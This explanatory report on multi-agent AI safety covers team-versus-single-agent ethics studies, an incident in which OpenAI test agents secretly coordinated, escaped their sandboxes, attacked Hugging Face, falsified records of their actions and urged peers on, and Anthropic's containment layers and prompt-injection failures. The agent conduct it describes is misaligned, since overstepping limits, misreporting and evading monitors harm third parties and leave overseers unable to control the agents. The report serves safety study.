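Disagreement can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects to lose 0.10 by launching too and 0.18 by waiting, because waiting lets the manager run only agent 2's campaign. The only equilibrium is for both agents to launch.

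In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues give an example of cyber-defence agents owned by two rival countries. If both agents wait, each side gets a payoff of 6. If one side acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, so the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

When the payoffs are shared, the problem comes from the person's mistakes. A person who never erred would always pick the best outcome still available, so waiting could never be worse than acting. Agents built on language models don't calculate expected payoffs as the theorem assumes, so it can't be used to estimate how often real teams fail. But it shows that testing each agent alone can't rule out failure. It also gives designers a reason to divide work into parts whose effects don't interact, since that brings a network closer to the case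 in which corrigibility carries over from the agents to the team.

### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

Experiments with language models have found a similar gap in ethics. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client, in scenarios based on cases where US agencies had penalised companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two, the agents wrote software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

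With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI judge scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing their source and found the same pattern, giving the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72.

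The gap varied little across the 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents that Shen and colleagues tried, which included strict hierarchies and flat groups, but it did depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, while two OpenAI models had no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't format its emails to teammates correctly.

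The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent divided the task, and agents with a narrow part, such as a financial projection, rarely considered the ethics of the whole. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal left out the objection. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal.

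People can also exploit this division of work. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. Working in a group can also give agents a reason to misbehave. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, one agent justified continuing an attack by pointing to its peers.

### Diffusion of responsibility

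In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the causes, using versions of the same tasks and five Claude models. Their basic software team had a project manager and eight coders, who shared files but could not message one another.

In the sepsis task, agents built a program that decided whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

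In the news task, the agents' program chose 50 articles from a pool of 90. Half of the pool was misinformation, which attracted more views than the other articles. The safety score was the share of chosen articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how much lower the basic team scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
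| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12–17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12–17 points |

A gap of 59 points means 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another. In the consulting tasks, where an AI judge again scored ethics from 1 to 7, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most of the newer models had smaller ones.

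Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In the sepsis task, each coder wrote one part of the program, and often nobody ran the finished program on real patient records. When an agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, it was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Some agents said another agent should fix it, some argued it needed no fixing, and some said nothing.

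To measure this, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for about 84% of the gap.

That figure describes a correlation. The researchers chose each team's structure at random, but they didn't control whether its agents ran tests, and something else may have caused both the testing and the better scores. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance. Agents noticed harm in only 7% of the basic team's runs on that task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

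### Which changes to the team helped

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the basic team:

- **Group chat:** all nine agents could post questions and warnings in one place.
- **Review:** each coder needed another agent's approval to finish. The reviewer was a dedicated partner, a fellow coder or the manager.
- **Safety lead:** the manager named one coder as responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.
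- **Safety specification:** before dividing the work, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system required and gave it to every coder.

The next table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, with the gain from using a single agent for comparison.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |
| Group chat | +13 points (could be chance) | +4 points |
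| Safety lead | +26 points | +2 points (could be chance) |
| Safety specification | +15 points | +5 points |
| Safety lead and specification | +32 points | +9 points |

No form of review reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

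The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the whole program and fixed problems about as often as single agents did. The specification didn't change how often teams tested, but it apparently made each coder more cautious. This may be why combining the two was the most dependable option. With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the sepsis score by 84 points, so the basic team can have caught at most about 16% of cases on average.

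In another variant, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. On the sepsis task this didn't close the gap, but giving the same duty to one agent usually did. The consulting teams with Opus 4.1 also improved when an independent ethics lead had authority over them, and then scored better than a single agent.

A higher score isn't always a better result, though. A program that treats everybody catches every sepsis case but costs $4,000 a patient. Some of the gain therefore comes from striking a different balance between safety and cost rather than from better work. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows what the model does when given the whole problem.

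### One agent for everyone or one for each user

All the agents in those teams worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share something scarce. They compared a team of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in four environments:

- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, but the shared budget can't cover them all.
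- **Merge queue:** four programmers want to add corrections to a shared program before a deadline, and there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so someone with a routine appointment has to move.
- **Personal assistants:** a group orders food or books a trip together, and one person makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

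In the first two environments, the score is the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved. In the clinic, it is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In these results, the agents in each team could communicate.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
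| Merge queue | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% / 70.5% | 74.2% / 65.3% |

In the personal-assistant environment, the coordinator fulfilled the special request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents instead interfered with other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall because at least one agent was cutting the less valuable work.

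In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Messaging didn't always help. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without a message channel and 69.5% with one, perhaps because they already had enough information in the shared patient notes.

Timing was the main problem for the personal assistants. Someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs. But the request had reached the text that agent was working from in only 47–67% of them, because the agent ordered too soon.

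### Instructions and enforced rules

Some fixes in these studies are instructions, which work only if agents follow them, while others are rules in the software that agents can't skip.

Naming a safety lead, like providing a safety specification, is a way of instructing the agents. Every coder could already edit any shared file, so naming a lead changed only what the agents were told about their duties. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. The safety lead may have done better because it had a more specific job, which was to make sure that the whole program worked safely.

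Instructions also worked well in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, such as relatives, and finish booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' results. In the merge queue, a lead who announced the order of priority and dropped the last item brought both models to 97%. Opus 5 did about as well without a lead once its agents had the order.

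The same approach helped the personal assistants less. House rules against ordering early and overriding other people's choices improved the results, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator and kept overriding one another.

The researchers then tested fixes in the software by rerunning orders that had gone wrong. Since a rerun can succeed by luck, they also reran some without any change.

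| Change | Opus 5: request kept | Sonnet 5: request kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Both changes were enforced, but only the second addressed the cause of the failure, because a lead can also order before reading the messages. Mandatory review had the same weakness in the software teams, since a system that requires approval can't make the reviewer examine the work properly. Software rules therefore work best when a program can check the condition itself, such as whether a message is still unread.

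A rule that blocks an order while any messages are unread could delay it indefinitely if messages kept arriving, so a real system would need a time limit or a cut-off for new requests.

With the computing budget, the researchers tried both kinds of fix. In one version only the lead could start, stop or resize jobs, and in the other the lead only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator. But every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. That difference in wording may explain some of the leads' advantage.

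None of the studies tested whether a lead still helps when another agent resists it. An agent with a conflicting goal, like those that fought over one program in Anthropic's experiment, might ignore a lead that only gives advice, but it couldn't ignore one that held the only working controls. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the lead ran on the same model as the coders, so it may have shared their blind spots.

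### The case for training individual agents

Having a safety lead requires someone with authority over the whole team, and locking orders requires someone who runs the ordering system. Agents that meet by chance on a shared service may have neither. Good training stays with an agent wherever it works, which is the strongest reason to focus on individual agents.

There is evidence that a newer model can help teams too. When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams nearly vanished on two of the three kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. Single agents improved only slightly, so the gap narrowed mainly because the teams improved.

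In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, by about 0.21, and left the gap between them at 0.14. This is still an improvement for anyone who cares more about the result than the gap, because a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

Team remedies also depend on well-trained individual agents. A safety lead is useful only if the model in that role tries to prevent harm. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, ethics scores rose as the share of agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics fell.

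But later models did not keep the improvement seen in Opus 4.5. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all had gaps of at least 35 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies organised their teams differently. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in the first study and 5 in the second. Still, newer models with further training did not reliably make safe teams.

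Some of the gap may come from good training. Developers teach agents to do what they are asked and not to interfere with other things, which limits the harm a mistaken agent can do. In a team, this also leaves no agent checking the team's overall work. An agent trained to step in wherever it saw a problem might close the gap, but it would also be more likely to overwrite other agents' work. A team can avoid both problems by naming one agent as lead and allowing only that agent to intervene in the others' work.

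Training individual agents well is therefore necessary, but it doesn't replace testing the whole team on the kind of work it will do. Such testing takes a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a public test called MAMUBench, and running each of them once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

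## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to work together, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts studied during six days at OpenAI. The three researchers, from the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information. Because there was too much text for three people to read, they relied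 on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch these agents lying but were not confident that they would have noticed, so their counts are best read as approximate.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without internet access, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

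Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

All the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They divided up work, put holds on shared files and vetoed one another's plans. Some ran experiments for the group even though doing so ruined their own chances at the test.

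Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this improved their scores.

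### Timeline

Agents had first used the package service this way two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the research model.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the package service to reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
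| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the package service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service and restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
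| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and makes the link public |

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The company blamed the intrusion on "an autonomous AI agent system" and had used its own AI to detect it.

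OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents suddenly stopped running, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, six days before OpenAI's second alert.

### How long each response took

OpenAI's records make it possible to time each part of the response delay.

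| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First message to first sighting by staff | about 14 days |
| First sighting to first security alert | about 32 days |
| First alert to first shutdown | 8 days |
| Rebuilt service online to renewed internet access | 47 hours |
| Renewed internet access to second alert | 11½ days |
| Second alert to the start of the final shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Staff had the important facts long before they acted on them. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. But OpenAI says that when the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security fault, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, and carried on.

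In the second round, detection took up 98% of the delay, so a faster shutdown after the alert would have shortened it very little. A faster shutdown would still have been worthwhile, because in the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

The final shutdown happened in stages. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but a kill switch works only on agents the operator can find, and on 29 July OpenAI found one more version still in use.

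### Which monitoring was running

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional cybersecurity tool, which looks for suspicious activity on networks and accounts.

Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have revealed much more, because many of them wrote plainly that they were cheating or exceeding their task. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used hindsight from this incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour.

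Records of what agents did are less dependable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of one of its actions. All the cases they saw were small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI missed some cases. The agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, but a future model might.

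No agent alerted a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent even considered doing so. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to do it.

### Why clearing the message board did not work

Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' messages as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours later, and the hacking tests were paused for much of that time. The earliest agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 on 7 July, only three hours before the first successful connection.

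OpenAI had closed particular routes, but the rebuild left the causes in place, and the agents found other routes. The tests still contained tasks that no model had solved, the agents still had budgets that let them keep trying for days, and they still shared a service in which one agent could see traces of another.

The model had also learned the habit in training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and some training tasks had rewarded it for getting around restrictions. The company later reviewed one of the training runs and found that probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on. Every new agent started with those tendencies, whether or not it could read old messages. On 8 July, agents set up two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second, which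 became the main one, did not know about the first.

On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Cleaning up after a fault therefore requires finding everything the agents left behind, which is easier with a provenance record.

### Did the agents follow one another?

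Several agents cited the others as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A third agent then posted an order, with a six-minute deadline, to go ahead, and the second agent treated this as permission. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

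Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited objections. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first dropped it. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

But the agents may have been inclined to do this anyway. Many found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its users were not a representative sample. These 1,200 users were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to be among them. The agent that founded the main board had spent hours looking for a way around its task before asking anyone for help. Most users were also copies of one model facing similar obstacles, and copies tend to make similar choices even without contact.

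The agents' stated motives give some support to this second explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. According to the labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were doing work another agent had assigned them, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. People did little checking of these labels, and an agent's written reasons may not be what drives it.

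A fair test would give the same tasks to the same model with and without a message board. Neither report describes such a test, and OpenAI has closed off access to the research model. On present evidence, the order with the deadline shows that a message could overcome an agent's hesitation, but nobody knows how many of the 700 would have held back without such messages.

The board's effect on what agents could do is much clearer. After one agent found the credentials, hundreds could use them. Separating the agents would have prevented that sharing even if all of them had been willing to attack.

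### What the test conditions mean for ordinary use

OpenAI had switched off several of its usual protections to measure the models' full capabilities. Its products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they are carried out. OpenAI later reran the test with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried it on.

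These are preliminary results from the company whose models caused the incident, but they make it unlikely that ordinary ChatGPT users' agents behave like this often. Most users also don't ask for hacking, or let an agent work on one problem for days.

Some details of the incident are less reassuring. The agent that sent the first message on 12 May needed a protein database, and the one that tried to break through to the internet four days earlier was filling in a spreadsheet. Neither had been given a hacking task, but both were blocked on their tasks and had access to a shared service. Plenty of companies could create those conditions by accident. Although the research model did most of the damage, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data.

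A low rate of misbehaviour also protects a network less than it protects a single user. If safeguards cut the breakout rate from 1% of agents to 0.01%, a company running 10,000 agents would still have one breakout on average, and a 63% chance of at least one if the agents behave independently. A single breakout may be enough to put the whole network at risk if agents can share what they find.

### What OpenAI changed

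OpenAI removed the package service from these environments and now runs high-risk work in stricter sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. It is also building a tool to halt all work of a given type across the company. Models are being trained to report a broken task or stop instead of looking for a way round it, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.

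The reported 30-minute response target consists of two rules. The first is a goal to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The second covers the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

Under this second rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the rule depends on someone having classed the alert as severe, and in June the responders underestimated a genuine alert. In August, OpenAI was still drawing up its severity levels, which it said would cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

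Automatic shutdown was also still a plan. The company was working on a system to end tests when staff did not answer a page quickly, and described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as its "end goal".

### What an hour's delay allows

If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the decision to pause comes an hour after the monitor detects the problem. Detecting the problem and stopping the agents take additional time.

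The doubling model gives a rough estimate of how much the number of agents involved can grow in that hour. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, which implies a doubling time of about 31 minutes. At that rate, the number would grow less than fourfold in an hour, but about 1,600-fold in the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July.

The network's actual growth soon slowed. After six hours, only 76 agents had posted, and many of the later arrivals came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI had launched no more agents, the network would have stayed much smaller.

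If staff had responded within an hour of an alert, they could have prevented much of the harm to Hugging Face. An alert more than a day before the break-in would have left them most of a day to spare. Even an alert when the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server would have helped, because the agents took most of the next 13 hours to gain control of several groups of machines.

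Other steps were too quick. On 11 July, agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and the credentials were on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. This would have finished within the first of OpenAI's two half-hours. Pausing the agents after that would not have made the credentials secret again, though Hugging Face could cancel them.

People would fall further behind a faster network. With an hour's delay, the number of affected agents grows less than a hundredfold only if it takes more than about nine minutes to double. If it doubled every ten seconds, even a 30-minute response would come far too late. Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for a person but not the time needed to detect the problem, which accounted for nearly all of the delay in July.

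## Containing a team of 1,000 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated through a channel that nobody had meant to give them. Four months later, Anthropic described a run in which 1,000 agents had a shared channel from the start, within safeguards that the designers had set up beforehand. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) calls the run a toy experiment.

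The agents had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. The agents wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

### The task and the team

Anthropic's agents had already done this once, in August 2026. Dozens of them, directed by a researcher, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with about 6 billion output tokens. They used Prove2Me, a platform that tracked which statements still needed proof and kept each one in a separate file. The 1,000 agents ran on an early version of the model Claude Fable 5.2 and worked without the platform or the researcher. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

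The agents had a head start. Anthropic gave them the theorem and 59 milestones to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. It instructed one agent to lead and divide the work among 999 helpers. During the run, the software automatically sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Persistence contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, so such encouragement is safer when the agents can access very little outside their task.

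### One action from start to finish

Suppose a helper has an idea for proving one of the milestones. Its work passes through these stages:

1. The helper proposes a command or a change to a file. Before the action runs, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checks it.
2. The action runs in the helper's own sandbox, a small virtual machine with no internet access. Lean and its library of known mathematics are already installed there, so the helper has nothing to download.
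3. If the helper wants to share something, it has to use a gateway, the sandbox's only connection to the outside. The gateway carries requests to the Claude model, changes to the shared code, and queries to a shared database where agents claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.
4. The helper keeps its proof on its own branch of the code until it is ready, then submits it to the main version, where a grader checks it.
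5. A monitor that works from records, not live, reviews what the helper did.

| Layer | When it acts | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | All the time | Everything outside the agent's own machine |
| Classifier | Before each command or file edit | Whatever the action would have damaged |
| Gateway | When something leaves the sandbox | Systems that the agents have no reason to reach |
| Grader | When an agent submits a proof | The shared proof |
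| Monitor | Afterwards | Later work, if someone acts on its findings |

The monitor can't prevent the action it flags. The grader is an unusual safeguard because it judges an agent's work and not its conduct, so it could accept a good proof from an agent that did something forbidden while producing it.

The grader also limits cascading errors. Lean has already verified any result in the main version that a helper builds on, so one agent's mathematical mistake doesn't become the starting point for hundreds of others. Notes in the database lack this protection. The database can process simultaneous entries from 1,000 agents without garbling them, but it can't check whether they are true.

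Separate machines also had a practical purpose, because a single machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. When Anthropic ran that many on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. With separate machines, an agent that fills its disk mostly harms itself. It also can't stop other agents' programs, which Claude agents did when a faulty set-up put several of them in the same directory.

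### How much the classifier can catch

People could not have done the classifier's job. If each agent took one action a minute (a guess, for illustration), the team would have taken about 1.7 million actions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that a similar check, the auto mode of the company's coding agent Claude Code, stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, meaning steps beyond what the user wanted. The rate may well be different for agents writing proofs.

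With a miss rate of 17%, about 170 actions would get through if 1,000 agents each attempted one such action. An agent that made three attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one past the check (1 − 0.83³), if the attempts were independent. In practice they are related, since a check that misses something once will probably miss it again, and copies of one model tend to try the same things. Persistent agents can defeat automatic checkers, so the sandbox matters because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. A command that the classifier wrongly approves still runs on a machine with no internet connection.

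Even a monitor that judged every single action correctly could still miss an attack spread across many agents. Anderson notes that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the GTG-1002 hackers split their spying campaign among agents.

### Why a proof is easy to contain

The Fermat task needs nothing from the outside world. One company owns the model, the machines, the gateway and the database, so it can restrict or stop any of them without asking anyone. If a run goes wrong, the company can delete it, and no customer will notice.

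A program can also check the result, so people can know that the theorem follows without trusting the agents or reading millions of lines. Lean lets an author write a placeholder where a proof is missing, so the check must confirm that no placeholders remain and that the author hasn't added an extra assumption. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the August proof has no placeholders and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician to whom Anthropic showed that proof, considered such machine-written work robust enough for others to build on.

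People still have to read the statement the agents set out to prove and check that it matches what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, but few business instructions are that short or exact.

Agents with more ordinary jobs lose most of these advantages.

| Job | Does it need outside access? | Can a program judge the result? | Can the owner undo it? |
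|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sending email | Yes | Only details such as the address | No |
| Buying goods | Yes | Price and quantity, but not whether the purchase was sensible | Sometimes, if the seller agrees |
| Running servers | Yes, to live systems | Partly, by testing whether the service responds | Often, if a saved copy exists |

There is also no single owner, because the recipient of an email and the seller of goods have their own systems, perhaps with their own agents.

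Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of what can go wrong when agents have outside access. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and in other cases it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal. A sandbox does little to prevent mistaken submissions by an agent whose job includes filling in web forms, because the connection it needs for that work also lets through forms it shouldn't submit.

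Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes a test more like the Fermat task. A travel agency can't do the same, because its agents need live web access to book hotels.

### Products that need some access

Anthropic's products have to work on people's own files, so the company has had to decide how much access to give each product. The May account describes three designs.

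| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What one fault can damage |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat) | In a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Very little, since the container lasts for one session |
| Claude Code (programming) | On the user's computer, in a sandbox with no network access by default | The folder the agent is working in |
| Claude Cowork (office work) | In a sealed virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user has shared, and any services the user has connected |

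Claude Code at first relied on its users to approve each command and each change. They approved about 93% of requests, and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Adding the sandbox, which restricted what the agent could reach, let it act more freely within those limits and reduced the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic thought approval was the wrong approach for office workers, because most of them can't judge a line of computer commands.

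Several of the failures came through routes that someone had approved. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary tasks and, hidden among them, a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have helped, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

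The other case involved Cowork, which blocks most internet addresses but must reach Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to someone else's account on those servers. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company now treats approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there. It fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

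The same reasoning applies to the gateway in the Fermat run. It kept the agents off the internet but let through their database queries and code changes, so its safety depends on what the database and the code repository allow. For example, if any agent can delete any database entry, one agent could erase the whole team's task list by mistake.

Anthropic also noticed that the widely used isolation software held up, while the part that failed in the Cowork case was a filter the company had written itself. This is a reason to prefer old, heavily tested components, though they don't guarantee safety, since the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July was a commercial product.

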